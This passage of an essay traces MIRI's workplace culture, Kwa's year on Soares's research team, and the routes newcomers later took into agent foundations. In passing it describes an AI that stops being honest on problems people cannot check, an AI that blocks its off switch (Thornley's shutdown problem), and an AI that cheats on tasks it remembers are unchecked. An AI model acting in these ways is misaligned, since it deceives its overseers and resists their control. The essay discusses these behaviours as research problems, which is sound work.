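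Soares's example was Taylor's statement that he often spoke of a plan to save the world in which a limited AI would design nanotechnology that could copy a human mind into a computer. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he wasn't very confident in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor thanked him and linked to his correction from her post. She said she hadn't meant to imply that the plan was fixed or that the small group carrying it out had to be MIRI.

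Soares also endorsed a comment by the LessWrong user orthonormal, saying it more or less matched his own recollections. Orthonormal had worked at MIRI for almost exactly the same period as Taylor, expressed deep sympathy for her, and agreed that it was a good time to look again at the safety of organisations in the community, but saw a large distinction between MIRI and Leverage. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher MIRI funded but didn't employ, was also unconvinced by the comparison. She thought the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were probably acting in good faith, and that MIRI had certainly produced some valuable public research.

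Other people didn't recognise the place Taylor described. One had worked for both MIRI and CFAR, though never as core staff, and was close friends with perhaps half of CFAR's staff between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They hadn't much enjoyed either job, but only because of ordinary workplace problems unrelated to Taylor's post, and they were confident that neither organisation had done the kind of harm that Leverage had. However, this testimony mostly concerns the years after Taylor left, and staff outside research had no projects to keep secret from each other.

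Her second post met sharper criticism. LessWrong's moderators thought discussions like this one tended to go badly, so with her agreement they let readers vote separately on whether a comment was good and whether they agreed with it. They explained the trial in a pinned note, *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*. In the comments, Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". A MIRI employee in a non-technical job, whose time there had never overlapped with hers, complained that the post's 13,000 words left readers with a strong impression that its evidence didn't justify. Taylor objected that people were paying far more attention to her rhetoric than to her subject.

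The same employee thought that any paraphrase by Taylor was more likely than not to misstate what the speaker had meant. The employee accused her of twice misrepresenting the employee's own comments, and added that she was choosing to report remarks that had surprised or upset her. That selection could make most of her paraphrases wrong even if she was a good listener. Suppose she heard 200 remarks and misunderstood ten. If five of those ten sounded shocking, and so did four of the 190 she understood, then five of the nine shocking remarks would be misunderstandings. Her reports of single conversations therefore need more caution than her description of a rule she remembers contesting at the time.

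### Scott Alexander's explanation and Taylor's answer

Taylor had disclosed that she had a psychotic episode in October 2017, some months after leaving MIRI, and that it involved psychedelic drugs. She thought her experiences at MIRI had contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the author of *Slate Star Codex*, replied that she had left out what he considered the main cause, the circle around her friend Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI many years before. Alexander alleged that Vassar regarded ordinary society as thoroughly corrupt and tried to free people from its influence through difficult conversations and sometimes drugs. He also alleged that this made people connected with MIRI and CFAR paranoid about both organisations.

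Alexander said he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. He later added that he had talked to Vassar, who disagreed with his assessment. The two agreed that several people in the same part of the community had suffered related crises around 2017, and that Vassar had influenced some of them but may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, which Vassar denied.

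In *Occupational Infohazards* Taylor answered Alexander point by point. She had sensed that people around her were acting harmfully before she talked to Vassar about it, and found the conversations a relief. She had also taken psychedelics before she knew him well. She thought he was only a small part of what had influenced her. Her "highly-uncertain guess" was that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more, but she thought the situation at MIRI mattered more than any individual. Part of her job had been to think about extreme possibilities, including AI systems that torture enormous numbers of people, and she said secrecy made it hard to talk about the strain.

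Taylor also told readers that Vassar was her friend, which gave her a motive to protect him and had probably made her write more like a lawyer than she otherwise would. Vassar had made only a few comments on the draft. Alexander was also defending people he cared about, and had written that the community deserved a defence after Taylor blamed it for the crises. Neither could establish what caused an illness from recollections and comments on a website.

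The dispute over Taylor's illness has little bearing on whether MIRI had a rule against asking about projects. Soares, who had no reason to share Vassar's opinion of MIRI, also remembered closed projects and long arguments about what was private. If Alexander is right, Vassar's influence may have led Taylor to see sinister motives behind a clumsy policy. That would cast more doubt on the parts of her account that depend on her reading of other people's intentions, such as her belief that leaders wanted to cut her off from critics.

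Vassar was one of those critics. Taylor says he gave her more useful information in 2017 than anyone else, mainly by questioning MIRI's ideology, and that Salamon was unhappy about his influence. She had also heard that Soares complained about Vassar distracting MIRI's employees. Soares said he remembered only a different visitor, who spent a lot of time talking to one researcher. He had asked the researcher whether the conversations were welcome, and left the two alone when the researcher said yes. Taylor corrected her post and said she had probably heard the story second-hand.

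### Whether people could dissent and stay

Taylor's first post had a LessWrong score of more than 200 before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote her second post, the first had fallen to 61 and his comment had reached 382. She inferred that readers thought he had discredited her.

The scores don't count people, because one person's vote can be worth several points. Readers also had other reasons to vote against the post. Some were angry that Taylor had used Curzi's account to discuss MIRI. One pointed out that Taylor's post had attracted more than three times as many comments as Curzi's, where discussion had stopped for a day. Still, the fall of about 140 points could easily discourage another former employee from writing. That person would have seen that readers might spend as much time on the writer's friends and mental health as on MIRI. They would also have seen that Taylor's former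 boss wished her well, asked permission before criticising her second post, and accepted that she was telling the truth as she remembered it.

While Taylor worked at MIRI, she argued with its leaders about when AGI would arrive and about secrecy, and she says she criticised MIRI's ideology more than other researchers did. She told Soares that she wasn't accusing him of coercing her on purpose, and that she had overestimated the danger she was in. Soares thought she had felt pressured into his way of seeing things despite his considerable efforts to prevent it. A researcher can feel unable to dissent even when the boss tries to make it easy, particularly if the boss believes that publishing the wrong blog post could contribute to the end of the world.

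In her first post, Taylor doesn't say outright that she left because of any of this. A researcher who thinks AGI is far off and secrecy is harmful has good professional reasons to leave an organisation that believes the opposite, however kind its members are. MIRI's research staff was small, so the departure of even one researcher who had worked on logical induction was a serious loss to agent foundations. Orthonormal left at about the same time and did not think MIRI resembled Leverage, so the culture Taylor describes can't explain all the departures that summer.

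## Accounts of MIRI's research team in 2022 and 2023

Five years after Taylor left MIRI, Soares began mentoring a new team of young researchers there. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a written conversation in which Kwa, a member of the team, looks back on the year. Three of his colleagues added their views, and Soares replied. Kwa was underwhelmed by what the team had produced and found the work frustrating. He put this down to the team's inexperience, Soares's "somewhat eccentric research methodology" and the difficulty of communicating with Soares.

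### How the team formed

Kwa worked at MIRI full-time from September 2022 to March 2023, then quarter-time until September. The team began with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a programme that trains and mentors newcomers to alignment. Jeremy Gillen, who had worked with Larsen on similar topics, joined in May.

The project grew out of a personal connection. Soares recalls that Hebbar asked his opinion of some attempts to think concretely about a danger Soares had described, then suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to pay for this but reluctant to give it much of his time. They settled for occasional attention from Soares, which he called a "sad/grudging shot", and Hebbar got a budget to hire the others. Kwa joined because Hebbar had impressed him and he saw a small chance that Hebbar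 and Soares would achieve something big together.

Strangers could apply through MATS. MATS (2022) advertised 17 mentors, including Hebbar and Soares, and asked applicants for a CV and written answers to the mentors' questions. Successful applicants could receive up to $22,000. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, a forum post from October 2022, reproduced the questions for Hebbar and Soares and encouraged more people to attempt them. One question asked applicants to choose an alignment proposal and test it against arguments from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, looking for flaws in both the proposal and the arguments. Applicants could instead describe a program that would make as much diamond as possible if run on an infinitely fast computer. Diamond is far easier to define than human values, but the program must still recognise diamond after learning that diamond is made of carbon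 atoms.

MIRI planned to pay around $5,000 for excellent answers, and it wanted to see failed ideas too. Someone with no friends in Berkeley could prove their ability this way, and the diamond question didn't require them to have read Yudkowsky. Two of the team's six members came through MATS, although Larsen had already taken part in an earlier round under John Wentworth. MIRI also didn't insist on experience. According to Kwa, Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience.

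### What the team worked on

The team set out to study the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a way alignment might fail. Kwa describes it as the observation that, under some conditions, an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. For example, an AI trained to be honest about problems people can check might learn to solve problems they can't check, and stop being honest about those. The project later turned into a search for basic insights about idealised "consequentialist cognition", or reasoning that chooses actions by their expected results. The team usually gave up on an approach after a few days to a few months, because it was intractable or wasn't what they really wanted.

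Barnett remembers the team's aim changing. At first they asked how various alignment proposals would break. They then tried to understand Soares's view of the problem, which led them to study cognition. Later, Soares seemed to think this had been the goal from the beginning. Barnett says they did not understand what Soares wanted until around June 2023, by which time it was "too little, too late".

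Gillen describes trying to build a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. An agent that wants diamonds could replace its crude picture of gemstones with a detailed one of carbon atoms while keeping the variable its goal refers to. Barnett noticed that Gillen's agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to predict its own future planning, one of the difficulties that had led MIRI to logical induction years earlier. Gillen learned a lot from reaching the same difficulty himself, but says the exercise produced no insights new to other people.

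### Confidentiality and outside criticism

The team needed Soares's approval to share his ideas with outsiders, but could share its own as it saw fit. This rule was hard to apply because the point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before showing anyone an idea, the team would have needed a long conversation about which parts of it came from him. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything, and he came to think that the risk of helping AI companies didn't justify so much caution.

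Confidentiality also applied within the project. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas about AI from the team because they were close to insights about making AI more powerful. He thought good researchers could manage without them, and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Former MIRI employees have complained of having to build one piece of a project without knowing its purpose. Kwa's team, by contrast, was given no piece to build and had to find a solution to part of the problem almost from scratch.

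When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had formerly recruited for MIRI, he pointed out so many problems with the research that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. Kwa also thinks they should have looked at more of the existing research on AI systems that reason with symbols and logic. They had read a few papers on programs that solve logical puzzles and written one themselves, but never worked out why most such approaches to AI had failed.

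It isn't clear how much of this secrecy Soares required. He said his agreement with Hebbar made the others answerable to Hebbar and his judgment on confidentiality, and that he had tried to tell the whole team this. Kwa later clarified that there were only a couple of cases where Soares had insisted on approving what they shared, and that the team usually preferred to ask him. Gillen found the rules basically reasonable. So the team probably kept more to itself than it had to, which is predictable when beginners are given vague rules about ideas that might endanger the world.

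### A research method that was hard to learn

Soares's method was to take two conflicting intuitions, that something is possible and that it is impossible, then study examples and try to prove theorems until the conflict disappeared. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had done something similar when they tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Theorems show that this is impossible, since someone who orders tea might want tea, or might want coffee and be bad at ordering. Yet people often guess each other's goals correctly. Kwa noted that the Center's researchers soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, whereas his own team never did. He guessed that the Center's problem had been simpler.

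Kwa felt competent at studying the intuitions but never learned to find them. In one exercise, the team considered Asher, who drives past a cliff on the way to work. Asher feels able to swerve over the edge, but if physical laws determine everything that happens, Asher was never going to swerve. Kwa thought the puzzle was just a confusion about the word "could", which can describe either the feeling of having a choice or what the laws allow. But he thinks that anyone who stops there no longer feels the conflict and won't go on to ask what an agent is doing when it considers options it won't take, a question that can lead to functional decision theory. The exercise therefore works only for people who still find the puzzle interesting after seeing the easy answer.

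Kwa also thought the problems were too hard to practice on. He argued that learners should choose problems they can solve at least half the time. A researcher who tries a new approach each month and succeeds half the time has about six successes a year to learn from. A researcher with a 5% chance of success each time has a 54% chance of having none in a year. Kwa said the team learned very little from the approaches it abandoned.

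His colleagues disagreed about how serious this was. Gillen found the complaint odd because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. He thought they had done so quite a few times. Hebbar said his own problem was concrete enough to work on, though still far from formally defined. He added that such work depends on a particular intuition, so one person may understand a problem well enough to study it but be unable to pass that understanding on.

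If Hebbar is right, deconfusion research would be hard for newcomers to join even in a friendly group that published everything. Its members could explain their results, but not always why they had found the question worth asking. The method wasn't impossible to learn, though. Gillen had been on the team for about four months when he wrote that he had learned more in the last six months than in any other part of his life. He joined about a month before the team, by Barnett's account, understood what Soares wanted, so he missed most of its confused early period. That may explain part of the difference.

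### Relying on Soares's judgment

Soares met the team for about one week in every six, for around four hours a day. If they met on five days, that was about 20 hours per session, or more than three hours a week on average, whereas MATS told its scholars to expect at least one hour a week. But if the team started in a wrong direction just after a session, Soares could take five weeks to notice. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would be more of a burden on him. The team could also send him messages, but found this less useful. Barnett thinks the team often lost several months to work that Soares didn't consider promising.

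Soares's reasons were hard to follow, which made the problem worse. Kwa says Soares would state a surprising claim about alignment as if it were obvious, without really explaining it, or would use an unhelpful analogy. When the team proposed training an AI to have some desirable property, Soares answered that you could train Kwa to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, and Kwa still couldn't beat grandmasters. He apparently meant that an AI may learn only a poor version of what its training rewards.

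Kwa disagreed with Soares on many points and thought he could be persuaded on perhaps a third of them, but he was afraid to bring them all up. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and the team learned to disagree with him less. Soares recalls being sad with this team rather than angry, which fits Kwa's account, since a mentor's despair can discourage questions as much as his anger, especially from people who admire him.

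In frustration, Kwa asked which other research Soares would approve of. They came up with two ideas. One was to build a system whose workings people could inspect and that could solve Winograd schemas. These are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to know what "it" means. The other was to study how neural networks imitate a style. Kwa worked on them on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been excited about either. Soares remembers saying that he didn't see how such a project would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he could learn from it. He had been trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity. He also objected that the hopes driving the project had not been his.

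The two accounts mostly agree about what happened. Kwa mistook permission for approval, which is easy to do after joining a project to learn one person's judgment. He had made a reasonable bet, and said that without Soares the team would have had nothing to set it apart from other junior researchers. But he couldn't tell whether the bet was failing, because the person who could best tell him was only occasionally available and the confidentiality rules discouraged him from asking anyone else.

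### The case for deconfusion research

Kwa came to doubt that alignment most needed theory. He noted that in the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that living things must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but scientists needed X-ray images to discover the structure of DNA. Kwa thought intelligence might be similar, and that researchers should collect more data from neural networks. He added that we could easily have discovered relativity if we had first noticed that clocks on satellites drift.

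A commenter who had studied neuroscience drew the opposite lesson, arguing that neuroscientists have collected ever more detailed data for a century and still understand little because only a theory can tell them which facts matter. Theory also contributed to the discovery of DNA's structure. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that the hereditary molecule must be stable, like a crystal, but without a repeating pattern, so that it could store information. The discoverers of DNA's structure credited him with guiding their search. Another reader objected that DNA isn't a crystal inside cells, so Schrödinger may have been right partly by luck.

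Kwa changed his mind about relativity, writing that Hendrik Lorentz had worked out the relevant equations by 1904 but that nobody had the theory until Einstein found it in 1905. He still thought that theory matters most early in a science and that experiments become more useful later, and he wasn't sure how far along AI was. Someone could reject or defend the method Kwa struggled with for reasons unrelated to Soares, though this debate can't settle whether MIRI's deconfusion research was good.

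Kwa's account is mainly evidence about one mentor, Soares. Kwa had said little to Yudkowsky and was partly repeating what others had told him. Soares was also uncomfortable with people writing "Nate / Eliezer" as if he and Yudkowsky were one person, and asked that any misunderstandings of him be limited to him. One participant in the discussion had heard many warnings that Yudkowsky was arrogant, but found him neutral or friendly every time they talked. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (MIRI, 2023) reported that Soares, Yudkowsky and Malo Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board had given each of them a separate research budget.

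### Soares's manner and MIRI's response

Kwa's dialogue prompted other people to describe their dealings with Soares, to the point that Kwa regretted how little readers were discussing research. A former operations worker, at MIRI from September 2017 to June 2018, said Soares had been hostile to him over minor office problems. He mainly wished someone had warned him during recruitment, because he would have quickly turned down the job. Soares thought the account was accurate but lacked context. He said he hadn't wanted the man to quit and was sorry the experience had been so bad.

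Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, said that a conversation in July 2022 upset him enough to end his enthusiasm for engaging with MIRI and the people around it. This is one of the few first-hand statements that someone's behaviour at MIRI drove away an established alignment researcher. Turner also said that a fair number of the current and former MIRI employees he had talked to got on fine with Soares.

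After that conversation, Soares emailed Turner that he himself should warn anyone who wanted to discuss alignment ideas with him. He says he warned Hebbar but not the people Hebbar hired, and agreed that he should have warned them too. He also wrote a communication handbook, which described how conversations with him could go wrong and suggested alternatives. Kwa's team saw part of it only after asking for advice on how to talk to him. Soares finished it around February 2023 but came to think it didn't help much, because nobody had asked to use any of the alternatives.

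Warnings might not have changed who joined. One member of Kwa's team would have liked to know about Soares's reputation beforehand but doubted knowing would have changed anyone's decision. Turner warned at least one later MIRI recruit and told them to ask around, but they joined anyway. People who admired Soares's research may have been willing to accept his manner, whereas the operations worker had less reason to.

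Later in 2023, Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's new research manager, announced several changes:

- Soares managed no staff, and new researchers would report to Thiergart and wouldn't need to deal with him.
- Anyone who wanted him as a manager would first see other people's accounts, talk to his former colleagues and read his handbook.
- They would start with a trial period and could change managers, see a therapist or leave with severance pay.
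- MIRI would write a communications policy that applied to everyone, including Soares.

Thiergart said that Soares's exceptional skills didn't excuse his behaviour, but that he cared deeply about his colleagues. Her statement is good evidence that MIRI took the complaints seriously, but it can't show whether the changes worked. MIRI's profile page, *Lisa Thiergart*, now lists her as a former research lead.

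Soares handed over leadership of MIRI to Bourgon in June 2023, before the public complaints, so the change wasn't a response to them. In the announcement, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years. Bourgon commented that most people at MIRI had grown more pessimistic about surviving AI, and that it had been hard on the organisation for both its chief executive and its founder to show their despair so openly. Low morale and open despair could have made people leave even if they had never had an unpleasant conversation with Soares.

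### What the members did next

When the project ended, Kwa planned to look for work with quicker feedback. He was most interested in studying the inner workings of neural networks and in "control", which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He advised anyone joining a similar project to have a few years of research experience and preferably deep knowledge of another field, such as microeconomics, so they could bring in new ideas. Barnett was trying to decide what he believed. He thought if MIRI was right about alignment, the technical problem might be too hard, and perhaps he should turn to communication and politics. According to MATS, Larsen left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and later joined the AI Futures Project as a researcher.

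Hebbar was still working on an idea he had started around the end of June, and said it wouldn't have existed without Soares. Gillen wanted to keep working on the most confusing problems because so few other people were studying them. On LessWrong, he now describes his research as mostly "vaguely agent foundations". At least one of the six stayed close to the field, and at least one went into policy, as MIRI was also doing.

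The team's experience applies only partly to agent foundations. Kwa sometimes called its work agent foundations, and Gillen ran into some of the field's older problems, but MIRI had a separate Agent Foundations team. That team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it, so an outsider would have had little chance of joining, regardless of Soares's manner. Commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said the Agent Foundations team had produced a lot of good research, which suggests that the failure of Kwa's project wasn't typical of theory at MIRI.

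Of these obstacles, the difficulty of learning deconfusion is probably the most relevant to agent foundations, which also depends on noticing confusions that other people don't find interesting. Confidentiality was probably less of an obstacle in agent foundations, since newcomers could study the field's published theorems and exercises without permission. Soares's manner would have affected mainly people who worked with him or, like Turner, chose to avoid MIRI after meeting him.

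## How agent foundations and other alignment research recruited outside the founding circle

If MIRI itself kept people out of agent foundations, the field should have grown once they could enter it another way. MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024. Since then, newcomers have been able to apply online for fellowships, attend conferences with free tickets, or work on related questions at a university, often without dealing with MIRI.

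### How MIRI gave up agent foundations

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. In June, MIRI (2024) said that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but no longer expected such work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

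In the comments under MIRI's newsletter (2024), one reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't support the research a pause was meant to allow time for, and how the researchers were "going to eat". A MIRI employee, who was glad the research existed, answered that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Someone helping the team find a new home at first thought the decision to end support was really bad, but after talking to the team concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organisation that didn't believe in their work.

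There was very little money for agent foundations outside MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding, and he asked readers for donations. A new organisation called AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only small amounts. These researchers were some of the field's most accomplished insiders, so a culture that was unwelcoming to outsiders can't explain their difficulty in getting funding.

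Some of them joined Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory, in 2026. Its founders came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that the team consists of himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Their projects concern how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. At least four of the five have worked at MIRI. The team wanted experienced researchers first, and MIRI had trained most of those in the field.

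### Fellowships and conferences since 2024

Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, advertised its first paid fellowship in September 2024. It received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, who joined someone Altair had already worked with. He noticed that most applicants either already belonged in spirit to the LessWrong community or seemed to be applying for anything to do with AI. He didn't describe a group of mathematicians or philosophers who had found agent foundations on their own. Fourteen applicants are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if hardly anyone outside the community knows that the field exists.

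Altair rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew so much, or were so far into their careers, that he would be no help to them. In a larger field, someone else could have mentored the more advanced applicants.

The fellows needed about three months to get up to speed, so Altair extended the fellowship. By mid-February he had spent about $24,000 of a $60,000 grant paying them for roughly 1,000 hours of work at $25 an hour. The fellows had written explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results. Altair thinks the LessWrong community is mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues, but he said the fellows had no papers because they didn't yet have results worth one.

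The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, paid for the next round. In 2025 Dovetail offered ten weeks of remote work, paid pro rata at £36,000 a year, with the possibility of staying for a full year. Candidates had a 20-minute conversation and an hour-long interview, received £200 to write a project proposal, and then discussed it for another hour. They could be anything from undergraduates to postdocs, and they didn't have to move to Berkeley or attend a retreat. They needed to be ready for graduate-level mathematics but didn't have to know any agent foundations, since Dovetail reasoned that nobody is an expert in it. Dovetail decided who could stay for the year partly by how well they fitted into the group's culture.

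Dovetail's members have included a Harvard undergraduate, a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London and someone trained in computational neuroscience. The later cohort had too many fellows to fit all their talks into one day. Dovetail recruited again in 2026, although its *Research Fellowship (2026)* was open only to people in the UK.

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for mathematical alignment research, holds the largest gatherings. It planned its first conference, in 2024, for more than 100 people. The announced speakers included Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, but also James Crutchfield, a physicist who studies complex systems. More than 100 people attended the 2025 conference, and Iliad expected 150 to 200 in August 2026. Tickets were free, and people who needed help with travel could ask for it.

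Agent foundations is only one of the topics at these conferences, and its own conference is much smaller. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for about 35 places at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2026. The conference was the third in its series, and its topics included decision theory and logical induction, as well as causality and bounded optimality, which academics developed independently of MIRI.

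Iliad also runs courses of three or four weeks and a three-month fellowship. It said it would select applicants for its programmes in the second half of 2026 on "estimated mathematical strength". Arthur Milchior faced a different test at MIRI's workshop, where he had enough technical ability but didn't know enough about AI safety. However, Iliad's courses cover alignment in general, so a mathematician who takes one may well choose an area other than agent foundations.

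AFFINE held a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau in spring 2026. Most of its 30 participants had a background in science, engineering or mathematics, and its mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Richard Ngo. In their retrospective, *AFFINE*, the organisers argue that researchers gain money and status from work whose value is easy to see, which draws newcomers away from foundational questions towards easier ones. Participants kept trying to produce something impressive even after hearing that nobody would judge them on it. According to one participant, the organisers stopped the event halfway through to tell everyone to worry less about output. These habits came from universities and ordinary jobs, so newcomers would have brought them to agent foundations even if MIRI had been perfectly welcoming.

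### The learning-theoretic programme

Kosoy's research in agent foundations uses concepts that computer scientists already know. Much of it concerns "regret", a standard measure in learning theory of how much an agent loses by not knowing the best strategy from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays 60 cents a play on average and another pays 40. An agent tries each machine 50 times, correctly identifies the better one, and plays only that one afterwards. Its 50 plays on the worse machine cost it about $10. That is 1 cent per play over 1,000 plays and a tenth of a cent over 10,000, so the average loss approaches zero as the agent keeps playing.

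This reasoning fails if one of the machines can destroy the agent, because then the agent can't safely try both. It also fails if none of the agent's hypotheses about the machines is true. Kosoy looks for guarantees that still hold in such conditions.

A learning theorist could see the point of Kosoy's programme without reading the Sequences, yet Arb Research counted only three full-time equivalents working on it. Familiar concepts were evidently not enough to make it grow. But Kosoy has also coined many terms of her own, and outsiders still have to find out that the work exists.

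### Academics who arrived by other routes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on how to build an AI that pursues a goal competently but lets people switch it off, a problem that MIRI researchers described in 2015. An AI that prefers to keep running may block the off switch, and one that prefers to stop may press it. Thornley's paper "The Shutdown Problem", published in *Philosophical Studies*, shows why the obvious solution, making the AI exactly indifferent between running and stopping, is fragile.

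Suppose an AI collects coins and is exactly indifferent between shutting down early with three coins and running longer for five. It prefers four coins to three, so it must also prefer shutting down early with four coins to running longer for five, which means one extra coin gives it a reason to get itself switched off.

Thornley suggests an AI that has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times, even if someone adds a coin to one of them. People often have preferences like this. For example, someone torn between two careers usually stays torn if one salary rises by $100. The AI would still want as many coins as possible for any given shutdown time. If blocking its off switch costs a coin, the AI ends up with one coin fewer no matter when it is shut down, so it has no reason to block the switch.

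This AI breaks one of the rules behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or value them exactly equally. People on LessWrong had often argued that an agent that broke such rules would make trades that left it worse off. Thornley replied there in 2023 that no theorem shows this for that rule, because the agent can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An academic had found a weak point in a common assumption of the community and built a proposal on it.

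He wrote that reply during a Center for AI Safety fellowship for academic philosophers. The fellowship let him work on the subject without joining MIRI, and the problem was already close to the decision theory that philosophers study. He wasn't a complete outsider, since he also worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism. By 2026 he was listed as a mentor for AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*.

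Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind came from academic AI. He wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter, who around 2000 had described an ideal agent called AIXI. This agent considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a precise theory developed outside MIRI. People still build on it, and Dellago is starting a safety organisation called AIXI Labs with others.

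Everitt and his colleagues use diagrams of cause and effect to study agents. They proposed that a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. A mouse that turns left to reach cheese would learn to turn right if that led to the cheese instead, whereas a ball rolling left down a slope would keep rolling left. This is one answer to Altair's question of how to tell whether a machine-learning system is an agent.

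Jonathan Richens, Everitt and others later proved a theorem that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and an agent is asked whether it would rather aim for the door to open more than 50 times in its next 100 pulls, or at most 50 times. A capable agent chooses "more than 50", but if the number is 90, it chooses "at most 90". By varying the number and seeing where the agent switches, an observer can work out that the door opens about 70% of the time, so the agent must have contained that information. Dovetail listed an extension of this theorem among its possible projects, and one of its fellows later extended it to agents that choose partly at random and can observe only part of their environment.

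The biggest attempt to bring in academics is UK AISI's Alignment Project. Its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people just starting to explore the subject. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The total funding is £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

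One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. Part of their project is about what an AI should be able to remember. Suppose an AI does ten tasks and its developer checks one at random. The AI gains 1 point each time it cheats, but the developer takes away 20 if it cheats on the task that gets checked. An AI that remembers the check can cheat safely on every later task. If the developer erases its memory after each task, every task has a one-in-ten chance of being the one checked. Cheating then gains the AI 1 point but loses it 2 on average, so it does better by being honest.

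The response to the Alignment Project is the best evidence that many academics will work on alignment if someone asks them in the right way. It doesn't show that they would have responded to MIRI in 2015. UK AISI offered grants of up to £1 million when AI was constantly in the news, and funded many kinds of research besides the theory of agents. But some academics did accept MIRI's invitation to its 2016 colloquium.

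Some academics want to do more research but don't have the time. *Steve Petersen seeking funding* requests 12k a semester to free Petersen, a philosopher, from teaching one of his courses. He has developed a theory of abstraction close to the work of John Wentworth and Eisenstat, and people in the field already collaborate with him, but his university job leaves him little time for research.

### Why interpretability grew faster

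Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is a useful comparison because many of its researchers come from the same community. They post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and many of them trained at MATS, which also trained people for Soares's team. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about interpretability too. When Thomas Kwa left Soares's team, interpretability was one of the subjects he most wanted to work on.

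Far more people have entered interpretability than agent foundations. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 in interpretability and several other areas of safety, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. The research organisation FAR.AI held a two-day workshop in London in March 2026 that included interpretability. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports more than 200 participants, while the agent foundations conference in Pittsburgh that same week had about 35 places. Neither of the larger figures is for interpretability alone, so the comparison is rough.

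This is partly because a beginner in interpretability can get an answer quickly, whereas Dovetail's fellows took three months before they could start. A student can download a small language model, record its internal activity while it processes 1,000 true and 1,000 false sentences, and train a simple classifier to tell the recordings apart. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on new sentences, the student has found a difference worth explaining. If it is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the student knows within a week or two to try something else.

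If both subjects shared a culture and only one of them grew, culture alone can't explain the difference. Someone defending the insularity claim could reply that the two subjects had different employers. Many of the jobs in agent foundations were at MIRI, and MIRI's secrecy, its habit of hiring people it had already met and Soares's way of mentoring mostly affected people who worked there or were trying to. A student of interpretability who disliked MIRI could go to Anthropic, DeepMind or a university.

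The number of employers in a field could greatly affect how much an off-putting culture harms it. Suppose each employer puts off 30% of suitable newcomers. A field with one employer loses that 30%. If a field has four employers and people who dislike one try the next, it loses only those who dislike all four, which is less than 1% if their reactions are independent. The same culture could therefore seriously harm agent foundations but barely affect interpretability.

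If this reply is right, agent foundations should have grown faster after 2024. Newcomers now have more ways in and are using them, but the field is still small. This isn't a clean test, because the field lost its main source of jobs at the same time as MIRI's rules stopped applying to it.

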